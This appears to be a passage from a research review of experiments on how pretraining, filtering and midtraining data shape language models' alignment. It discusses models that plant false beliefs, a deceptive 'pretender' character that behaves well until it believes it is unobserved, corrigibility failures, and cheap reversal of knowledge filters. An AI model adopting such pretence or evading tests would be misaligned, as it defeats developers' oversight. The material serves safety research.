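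Slocum and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the simple form of this mechanism. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written but came to believe them anyway. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions made no difference. Neither did first training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique. Starting each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Across model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false facts stayed level or rose with size.

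Documents worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. More varied documents also made the model more likely to apply a false fact to questions only indirectly related to it. Developers who want documents to work on larger models may therefore gain more from consistency and variety than from realism, at least when the documents teach facts.

One intervention did block learning. A model trained on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true did not believe them once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays roles but not its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction was less effective at blocking learning from documents. So a capable model could probably avoid being influenced by safety documents if it treated them as role-play, but noticing that they are artificial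 doesn't seem to be enough. These experiments did not test stories about virtuous AI systems, which are closer to role-play than a false claim in a textbook is.

### Characters that the text cannot tell apart

If an aligned character and one that only pretends to be aligned predict the training text equally well, the text cannot change the odds between them. This is called underdetermination. For example, if the pretender starts out three times as likely, it is still three times as likely after a trillion tokens of such text.

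The difference between a sincere character and one that only pretends matters more as models become more capable. A very capable model might be able to simulate a character that keeps up a pretence for years and recognizes when nobody is testing it. A small model cannot, so its training does not have to rule that character out. Because both characters pass the usual tests, the measured effect of an intervention could keep growing even if the intervention does nothing to favor the sincere character over the pretending one.

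Dearnaley debated this in an online forum with a commenter called Gurkenglas, who made a more extreme version of the argument. Suppose that training could produce a superintelligent model that has its own preferences about the world and understands that developers will use it only if it predicts text well. It will then predict text well whatever its preferences are, and act on them only in a situation that developers would never include in training. Gurkenglas's example of such a situation is the model reading a convincing argument against the training method itself. Developers who had such an argument would not use the method, so the training data can't contain one. The training documents would then have no effect on what the model does after reading one. Gurkenglas acknowledged that this conclusion follows only to the extent that training resembles Bayesian learning.

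Dearnaley replied that the training data does change the balance among the characters a base model can play, which the experiments by Tice and colleagues measure. He also argued that the longer a pretender waits, the more likely it is that researchers will discover it by examining its internal workings, or that a rival system will act first. He added that a hidden danger in fiction usually comes out before the end, so a long story without a betrayal is evidence that the character is not pretending.

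The strength of this evidence depends on how often the pretender would betray people when it had the chance. If it would do so with probability *h* at each opportunity, a document in which it passes up *n* opportunities provides −*n* ln(1−*h*) nats of evidence against it. If *h* is 1%, 300 opportunities provide 3 nats, which cuts the odds of a pretender by a factor of about 20. If *h* is one in a million, they provide only 0.0003 nats. Gurkenglas accepted that documents would soon eliminate a pretender that reveals itself at random. The remaining worry was a pretender that acts only when it is convinced that it is not in a test. Its *h* might be zero in every document that developers could write.

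Gurkenglas did find one of Dearnaley's suggestions new, that a model might stop distinguishing between the two characters if it never sees a case where they differ. Which character it would then keep may depend on how simple each one is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a theory of how networks come to predict their data in one way and not another. The log-odds between two predictors are the difference in how well they fit the data plus a term that favours the simpler one, so when they fit equally well, only simplicity matters. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), where *K* is the length of its shortest description and β is a constant.

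It is unclear which character is simpler. The honest one is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't need to keep checking whether anyone is watching. But a pretender could have almost any goal, including a very simple one, while an aligned system has to care about human values, which are complicated. Safety documents might still help indirectly by making an honest character easier for the model to represent, but nobody in the debate offered a way to measure that.

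Dearnaley himself expects some interventions to weaken. He thinks filtering out specific dangerous knowledge may work less well on very capable models, because they could fill in the gaps. He expects documents about aligned AI to keep helping, since the starting odds matter to a Bayesian of any ability, but perhaps for less of training, because a more capable model presumably updates more as it trains. He called this speculation without data. As in the example of the 2.1-nat shift, the documents raise the starting odds of the aligned character, but a more capable model may need less contrary evidence to overcome them.

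## Models trained from scratch with documents about AI behaviour

The most direct way to measure how documents about AI affect a model is to pretrain several models whose training data differ only in those documents. Few groups have done this because it is expensive. Tice and colleagues did it at one model size, which shows how large the effect can be. Minder and colleagues used two sizes, which gives a first indication of how the effect changes with size.

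### Four models with 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues trained each of their main models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which cost about $35,000 per model. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they used a program to remove nearly everything that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace it. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations take the aligned action (for one model) or the misaligned action (for the other).

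Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the system's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 such questions from writings on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, the researchers also generated training documents about similar situations, on average about 2,800 aligned ones per question. They generated none for the 1,503 questions from a textbook.

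| Training text | Misalignment rate, questions matched to the documents | Misalignment rate, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents shifted the log-odds of misalignment by about 2.1 on the matched questions and 2.3 on the held-out ones, so the model had not simply memorized answers. Removing text about AI shifted them by 0.6 and 0.9. The held-out questions are still quite close to the training documents. One model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover risks such as deception and power-seeking.

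All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The researchers also tested the models with several system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before a conversation. When the system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The difference in log-odds was 1.6 with this prompt, 1.6 with a prompt that said only that the model was an AI assistant, and about 1.3 with no system prompt. Post-training therefore removed roughly 25% to 40% of the original effect.

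This post-training was mild by commercial standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, not about AI systems that deceive or resist their developers. Without a system prompt, the model trained with aligned documents got slightly worse during post-training, going from 9% to 13%, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch. They leave open whether the effect would survive longer and better-targeted post-training. OpenAI later examined that question in an imitation of its own production pipeline.

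After post-training, and with the same helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the model trained on misaligned documents had a misalignment rate of 21%, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. One possible explanation is that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The documents raised misalignment in the base model but lowered it in the assistant, so a trend measured on base models may not hold for the assistants built from them.

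The aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes misaligned much more broadly. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining text consistently helped. After harmless fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' misalignment rates were about the same as after post-training.

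These experiments don't show how the effect changes with capability, because every model had 6.9 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each mixture, so their error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting each question but not between training runs. They describe the scaling behaviour as unknown, and ask whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a larger model and whether the effect would last through much more post-training.

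Two of their side results hint at opposite answers. In one, they replaced documents about the test situations with stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and the stories had much less effect. One explanation they offer is that a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. If so, the same stories should have more effect on a more capable model.

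The other hint comes from two openly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose training did not include these documents. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, they chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. They are much more capable, averaging 64% and 66% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text. So a more capable model can choose the misaligned action about as rarely without the documents as a weaker one does with them, which leaves fewer percentage points to gain. The documents' effect in log-odds could still be just as large. OLMo's developers also used different post-training, so greater capability may not be why those models did well.

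### Writing a persona into web pages

Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe what AI systems do. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues instead had the future assistant comment on ordinary web pages in its own voice.

The researchers used a classifier to score how harmful each document was, then selected all the documents above a threshold and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of the corpus. A language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short reflection on it, averaging 53 tokens. The model followed a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and manipulation, and cited the articles that applied. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special marker that would later open the assistant's turns in conversation. They prevented the model being trained from using the reflection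 when predicting the rest of the document, so that it would learn the document as though nothing had been inserted. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

The models were then fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations. The same language model wrote the assistant's answers, following the same constitution and again citing its articles. Every model in the main comparisons, including the untreated ones, got this post-training, so any difference between them must come from pretraining.

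The content of the reflections seems to matter. At the smaller scale, the researchers replaced them with summaries of the documents or with third-person reflections. Models trained on either replacement scored close to the untreated model on questions about the constitution, so it is unlikely that the reflections helped only by adding well-written text to a messy corpus.

The models took three kinds of test. The constitution test has 678 questions, each with four plausible options, only one of which complies with the constitution. The 217 questions that a small reference model usually got wrong form a hard subset. Each AI-risk dilemma offers a choice of two actions, and neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted these dilemmas. The third test measured the success rate of eight sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to make a model comply with harmful requests.

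### From 1.7 billion to 3 billion parameters

The table gives the gains, in percentage points, from inserting reflections throughout pretraining. The smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Test | Gain over the untreated model, small → large | Gain over late insertion, small → large |
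|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas | 2 → 18 | 4 → 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | 6 → 18 | 7 → 14 |
| All constitution questions | 11 → 12 | about the same |
| Jailbreaks | about the same | late insertion as good or slightly better at both sizes |

The gain on the dilemmas also grows with model size when measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. The small models had misalignment rates between 63% and 67%, where a 2-point gain is a shift of about 0.1 in log-odds. An 18-point gain is a shift of at least 0.7, whatever the starting rate. The gain on the constitution test is also flat in log-odds. Reflections raised the small model's score from 26% to 37% and the large one's from 55% to 67%, a shift of about 0.5 for each.

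The intervention had more effect on the more capable model, which seems to support the matching view, but the details fit that view's explanation less well. If larger models respond more because they fit their documents more closely, the gain should grow on questions the documents cover directly. The gain hardly changed on the constitution test, which is the closest to such questions. It grew on the hardest questions and on dilemmas that the training never targeted. A more natural reading is that the intervention was stronger because the larger model was better at generalizing the reflections to new cases.

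The dilemmas fall into seven categories of risk, and early reflections helped most with deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a measure of success. The one exception was corrigibility failures, where an AI system resists people's attempts to modify it. The untreated large model did best in this category, which may matter most to developers who want to be able to correct their models.

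The effect was greater in the larger of the two models, so it need not shrink as models improve, at least in this range. Comparing only these two models can't establish why it grew. Parameters and tokens both increased, tokens per parameter rose from about 59 to 167, and the architectures differed. The share of documents with reflections stayed at about 10%, so their number rose from 10 million to 51 million. Any of these changes could account for the larger gain.

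Chance could also account for some of the apparent growth in the effect with model size, because the researchers trained each version only once. Two of the five versions at each size, the ones that got reflections in midtraining, were not pretrained separately but started from copies of other models saved just before the end of pretraining. The evidence for a growing effect therefore comes from only one run with early reflections at each size. The published confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between runs.

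The scoring method is another reason for doubt. When asked to pick a lettered option, the models chose the first one about 95% of the time, whatever its content. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated each question so that each option appeared once in every position, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. This is a sensible way to detect a weak preference, and a much larger model got similar scores on the constitution test whether it was scored this way or answered normally. But the small models' scores measure a slight lean towards one option, which may be a poor guide to what a model would do if it had to act.

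The small models may also have scored too close to chance for the tests to show an effect. On the hard constitution questions, where guessing would score 25%, four of the five small models scored between 27% and 29%. It is less clear whether they were near chance on the dilemmas, where misalignment rates were 63% to 67%. Guessing would produce a rate above 50%, because both actions count as risky in some dilemmas. A model could also favour risky actions for superficial reasons, such as a tendency to choose options containing words about learning and creativity.

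Researchers should be able to separate the effect of parameters from that of tokens without another pretraining run. dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, the team's download page for the larger model with early reflections, includes a copy saved after 98 billion tokens. Someone could give that copy and a matching copy of the untreated model the same post-training, then compare the gain with the small model's 2 points. A gain near 18 would point to the number of parameters or the architecture, and a gain near 2 would point to the extra tokens. The comparison would be imperfect because the small model had finished training, whereas the saved copy was made while the larger model was still training at its full learning rate.

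### Early or late insertion

Minder and colleagues tested whether the order of training documents matters, which it would not if a model simply matched its training data. They trained one model on reflections spread throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections in midtraining.

On the dilemmas, inserting the reflections late didn't help at either model size. Models trained that way scored about 2 points worse than untreated models at the smaller size and about 1 point worse at the larger. Only early insertion showed a benefit over untreated models that grew with size, from about 2 points to 18. A developer who took a large existing model and added the reflections at the end might not see that growth.

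Tice and colleagues got quite different results when they varied the timing of their aligned documents. The table gives misalignment rates on the matched questions, measured after post-training with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt.

| When the aligned documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
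| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| The last billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |

Before post-training, documents added late in training had more effect than documents spread throughout it, even when there were a tenth as many. Post-training removed that advantage, but documents added in the last billion tokens still worked as well as those spread throughout.

The two results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents match their tests more closely. Many of them depict an AI system in nearly the same situation as a test question, so a model that has just trained on them has a recent example to follow. Minder and colleagues' reflections are about web pages and don't cover the dilemmas, so a model must first form a general idea of the assistant's values, which may take longer. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in model size, post-training and almost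 everything else.

A third study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that the best time to start depended on the decoding method. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until the interventions started at 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They then added rewritten harmful pages, examples of refusals and, in some models, tags on harmful text. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the interventions started at 20% or 60%. With a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to a harmful-content tag, starting at 0% was best. A later start also meant fewer intervention documents, so timing and dose changed together.

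Results on jailbreaks have been less stable than those on values. In an earlier report on the 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder and colleagues concluded that early insertion protected better than late insertion. A reader pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant and came mainly from one set of attacks, which had a 0% success rate even against the untreated model. The later paper used more attacks, and late insertion did as well as early insertion or slightly better at both sizes. A single run at one size is weak evidence for choosing between methods, and the same caution applies to the growth on the dilemmas.

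### Persona binding

A model that has learned the intended persona may still not adopt it when acting as the assistant. Minder and colleagues call the step in which post-training connects the persona to the assistant "persona binding".

The large gain on the dilemmas depended on the matched post-training. At the end of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model with early reflections was only 2.8 points less misaligned than the untreated model. The gap had averaged 3.9 points over pretraining, so it had not been widening as the model saw more tokens. After the matched post-training, it was 18.2 points. When post-training instead used the same questions with ordinary answers from public datasets, early reflections brought no comparable gain on the dilemmas. The gain needed both the reflections and answers in the same style, since the untreated model had also trained on the matched answers.

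The persona selection model offers one explanation. The character in the reflections cites a constitution and explains its values, so answers in that style are strong evidence for that character, while ordinary helpful answers fit many other characters equally well. On this account, the reflections might have made a suitable character available without making it the default.

Both models may therefore have learned the persona from the reflections about equally well, and the growth from 2 to 18 points may have come from the larger model being better at recognizing it in the post-training answers. The small gap before post-training is consistent with this. However, the researchers tested the base models with plain text without the assistant's marker, so the test may have missed what those models had learned about the persona.

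Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the assistant retains something from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training answer that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that called for it. Averaged over five such articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The untreated model never cited it, because it had no way to learn that the article existed. However, citing an article is easier than acting on it, as shown by the models that quoted the trading charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

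These values were fairly durable once the assistant had adopted them. Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that produces refusals and, separately, replaced the models' learned conversation format. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in all the models, but those with early reflections still did better on the dilemmas and the constitution test. They also still did better after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, although every model got worse. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of the loss. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% made little difference to the dilemma results.

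Formatting details can also matter. In the earlier report, Minder and colleagues found that early reflections gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model no protection against jailbreaks if post-training used a different marker for the assistant's turns. At 3 billion parameters, matching the marker had only a small effect, and the style of the answers mattered much more. The answers and the set of attacks also changed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models bind to a persona more flexibly.

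Minder and colleagues used only imitation in the matched post-training. They did not test reinforcement learning, for which some developers now use about as much computation as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning might reward answers that the persona would not give, which could weaken the binding that the larger model's gain depends on.

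## Filtering experiments across model sizes

Minder and colleagues compared two model sizes. Researchers who remove text from training data have compared four to seven, because the effect is easy to measure even in small models by checking how well they predict text on the removed subject. These experiments give the clearest trends with scale, though mostly for models' knowledge rather than their behavior.

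### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They trained on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their document filter dropped whole pages that a classifier judged to be medical. The milder form of their token filter let the model read a medical token without learning to predict it. The stronger form, token removal, also replaced the token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

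Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents because medical content is scattered across pages. Only about 23% of pages had no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens on the pages the document filter dropped were not medical.

The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. Training on unfiltered data took about 7,000 times less compute to reach the same medical loss as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 30 times less to match the largest one trained with document filtering. Both ratios grew with model size. The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in performance on subjects outside biology and medicine.

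### What a compute slowdown measures

The figures of 7,000 and 30 are compute slowdowns. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models with different amounts of compute, and plot their medical loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Train a filtered model with compute *C* and measure its medical loss.
3. Read off the unfiltered curve the compute *C*ᵤ that gives the same loss.
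4. Divide *C* by *C*ᵤ.

In compute-optimal training, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million. The smallest model in the main comparison has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold estimate may depend on extending the unfiltered curve below that size, which would make it less precise than the estimate for document filtering.

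As an invented example, suppose the unfiltered loss is *C*^−0.10 and the filtered loss is *C*^−0.07. The losses match when *C*ᵤ^−0.10 = *C*^−0.07, so *C*ᵤ = *C*^0.7. The slowdown is then *C*/*C*ᵤ = *C*^0.3, which grows without limit as *C* increases.

| Compute *C* | Filtered loss | Unfiltered loss | Gap in loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.6166 | 0.5012 | 0.1154 | 8 |
| 10⁶ | 0.3802 | 0.2512 | 0.1290 | 63 |
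| 10⁹ | 0.2344 | 0.1259 | 0.1085 | 501 |

The gap in loss rises and then falls, but the slowdown keeps growing because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. On the unfiltered curve, lowering the loss from 0.6 to 0.5 takes about 6 times as much compute, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 58 times as much. The slowdown would therefore grow even if the gap stayed constant. If a filtered model stopped improving altogether, its slowdown would rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute.

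Whether filtering "gets more effective with scale" depends partly on the measure. The slowdown is suited to measuring how much training the filter has undone, and the gap to measuring how much worse the model's predictions are. Neither is enough to establish that the model is safe to release, which depends on what it can still do. In the table, the filtered model at 10⁹ has a lower loss than the unfiltered model at 10⁶. If the smaller unfiltered model was already too capable to release safely, the larger filtered one probably is too, however large its slowdown.

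### The trend in other experiments

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to 5 billion parameters. They removed Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but kept virology. They measured the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. This is roughly the inverse of a slowdown. As models grew, the ratio fell for the removed subjects and stayed about level for the kept ones. They did three runs at each size below 2 billion parameters, but only one each at 2 and 5 billion.

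One proposed explanation is that filtering has more effect on a large model because the model had more to gain from the removed text. On this account, a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts specific to the subject, which only the removed text contains.

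*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical content from the training data of similar models, in separate training runs. The results show how much the choice of measure can matter. The table gives each filtered model's extra loss on the correct answers to medical questions, in nats per token, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Extra medical loss, document filtering | Extra medical loss, token filtering |
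|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap from document filtering stays about the same as models get larger. This is compatible with the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering, because the same gap corresponds to more compute as the curve flattens. The gap from token filtering grows with model size, but the step to the largest model overstates the trend because the filter hid 20% of tokens for that model and 15% for the three smaller ones.

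The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can also grow with model size when the number of training tokens stays fixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and about 315 billion tokens each. Removing viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins, and the increase grew with each larger model size. The paper also used the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the rank correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered model. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

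These are single runs, and one virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best. The filter therefore did the most harm where there was the most to learn, which fits Roland and colleagues' explanation.

### Putting the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. As models get larger, this amount shrinks as a share of pretraining compute. The share shrinks faster for a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing filtering by token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the unlearning.

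The override dose can look tiny in absolute terms. At every model size, Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps a few dozen papers, for their document-filtered models to match the loss of unfiltered ones on such papers. That is too little text to teach a model medicine, and at that point the filtered models still answered medical questions as badly as before, or slightly worse. They had most likely learned the style and common vocabulary of medical papers. Override doses based on this kind of loss therefore understate how much text it takes to restore the knowledge.

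Maiwald and colleagues got a fuller recovery, including on the mutation task. The compute required rose from less than 0.5 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster per fine-tuning step, but not by enough to offset the larger gap they had to close. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

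A model can also learn the removed knowledge from documents that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues left half of their documents unlabelled, so the filter missed those on the removed subjects. An 800-million-parameter model then had the same loss as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, so the filter had done very little. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few found with a search tool. They also found that a mediocre classifier can still work well if developers set it to remove anything doubtful and then train with enough compute to make up for the useful text lost.

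### When unfiltered text makes a better model

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) might seem to contradict these findings. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto studied the filters that developers use to improve data quality, such as those that remove repetitive or non-English pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, repeating the data as often as was useful.

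Mohri and colleagues compared the raw text of their smallest sample with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the raw text, while a 15-million-parameter model did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. The researchers also added pages with the words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the originals by eight to one. Scrambled text can still teach a model which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

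They project that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat one popular filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations of training compute, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. The exact number is not very reliable because they extrapolated it from samples 24,000 times smaller.

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on general text, where a filter succeeds if the loss falls, while Rathi and Radford measured loss on the subject they removed, where a filter succeeds if the loss rises. In both cases, larger models learned more from the text that the filter would remove, which is a reason to keep that text if it is merely messy but remove it if it is dangerous.

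Safety filters also remove useful text. To catch 99% of medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi had to drop a fifth of all tokens, and most of the documents they dropped were not medical. This did not worsen their models' general loss, but they had more fresh text than they needed. Filtering could do more harm in the setting that Mohri and colleagues studied, where developers have more compute than data.

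Mohri and colleagues expect even a large model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. In their simple theoretical model, an answer is a vote among similar training examples, and filtering helps if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Stories about AI systems that deceive people seem closer to wrong answers than to scrambled pages, because they are clear examples of how an AI system might act. A model's tolerance for scrambled pages is therefore no reason to think these stories are harmless.

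### From missing knowledge to dispositions

Rathi and Radford hypothesize that their results extend to filtering for alignment, such as removing stories about misaligned AI. There is little direct evidence for this. Tice and colleagues reduced misalignment by removing text about AI, but they tested only one model size.

One reason for doubt is that a model can't work out most facts missing from its training data. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, because it had no information from which to derive the right answer. But a capable model can reconstruct the idea of deception from what it has learned about people. A user can also describe a deceptive character in a sentence or two of the prompt, while providing a working knowledge of virology would take far more text.

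According to Roland and colleagues, filtering affects larger models more when a subject contains many details that appear nowhere else. Deception and the pursuit of power contain few such details. If this explanation is right, it is another reason to expect the effect to grow much less with model size for dispositions than for medicine, and it might not grow at all.

Loss is also a poor measure of a model's dispositions. A high loss on medical text is good evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge, but a high loss on stories about treacherous AI would show only that the model is bad at predicting them. Such a model could still deceive people, and one that predicts the stories very well could never behave that way. To find out how filtering's effect on dispositions changes with model size, researchers would have to measure misalignment rates at several sizes.

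Deciding what to remove is also harder, because text that changes a model's character may not be recognizable by its subject, as medical text is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had all passed content moderation made models more misaligned. Filtering data by its predicted effect on the model led to the smallest increase in misalignment on multiple-choice questions in all four models tested, though a simpler filter tied with it on one. In a broader test of GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with this filter and 0.13 without filtering, a difference within the margin of error. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how well filtering works for different kinds of harm and whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless text.

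Filtering may also affect later safety training differently in the two cases. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. They think the filtered model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would not help a model recognize deception, which uses familiar words. They also cite earlier studies in which removing toxic language from pretraining made models worse at recognizing it.

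The results for medicine probably apply best to facts that a misaligned model would need, such as how a developer's monitoring works or what its test scenarios look like. A model can't easily deduce these facts, so removing them from the training data could affect larger models more, at least if the models can't search for them. Removing them would make deception harder to carry out, but there is no reason to expect it to make a model less inclined to deceive.

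## Midtraining experiments across model sizes

The filtering experiments on text stop at about 7 billion parameters because filtering requires pretraining a model from scratch. Midtraining experiments can use much larger models, since researchers can start from a model someone else has pretrained. They also usually measure a model's choices rather than how well it predicts text, so they are better evidence about dispositions.

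Baines and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available Chinese model with about 110 billion. The amount of synthetic documents ranged from 1 million tokens to 1 billion for the largest model. These figures count every document four times because the models were trained on each one four times.

### One set of examples, two motives

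The documents describe AI dispatchers who assign trading runs to ships' crews in an invented seafaring world. In one set, the dispatchers hire whichever crew gives the lowest total quote, a motive Baines and colleagues call Coin. In the other set, the dispatchers follow a Charter that never mentions cost. A crew qualifies for a run if its skill is at least the run's difficulty, it has done fewer than three runs that week, and it has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. If crews tie, it goes to the one that has waited longest since its last run. Any remaining tie goes to the crew with more deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lower registry rank.

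In one example, a run needs three sailors for five days, has difficulty 4 and requires skill in tide timing. Five crews with that specialty are available.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest charges 40 coins for mobilization, 20 per sailor per day for five days, and a 65-coin supplement for the specialty. Kest is the Charter's choice because it is the only crew skilled enough for the run. It is also the cheapest, so a dispatcher who cared only about money would choose it too. If Kest charged 240 coins for mobilization, its quote would be 605 and Uvara would be the cheapest, so the two motives would conflict.

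Baines and colleagues midtrained three versions of most models, one on Charter documents, one on Coin documents and one on ordinary text. After some general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each version on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples, in which both motives lead to choosing the same crew. They then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict, in which the Charter's crew cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest. The fine-tuning examples provide no evidence about which motive is right, so any consistent difference between the versions should come from the documents.

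### A minimum size for uptake

After training on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, GLM followed the Charter in 90% of conflicts, compared with 37% for the control version. After training on the same number of tokens of Coin documents, it chose the cheapest crew in 92% of conflicts, compared with 55% for the control version. The table compares the Charter-trained and control versions at each size.

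| Model | Dose (tokens) | Followed the Charter, control → Charter documents | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion | 50 million | 9% → 12% | 0.3 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 50 million | 22% → 65% | 1.9 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 50 million | 26% → 62% | 1.5 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 190 million | 43% → 75% | 1.4 |
| GLM, 110 billion | 190 million | 37% → 90% | 2.7 |

The models' response to midtraining changed most between 4 and 12 billion parameters. At the same dose, the 27-billion-parameter model responded no more than the 12-billion one. GLM responded more than either, but it comes from a different family. It is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 12 billion parameters per token, so by that count it is no larger than the 12-billion-parameter model.

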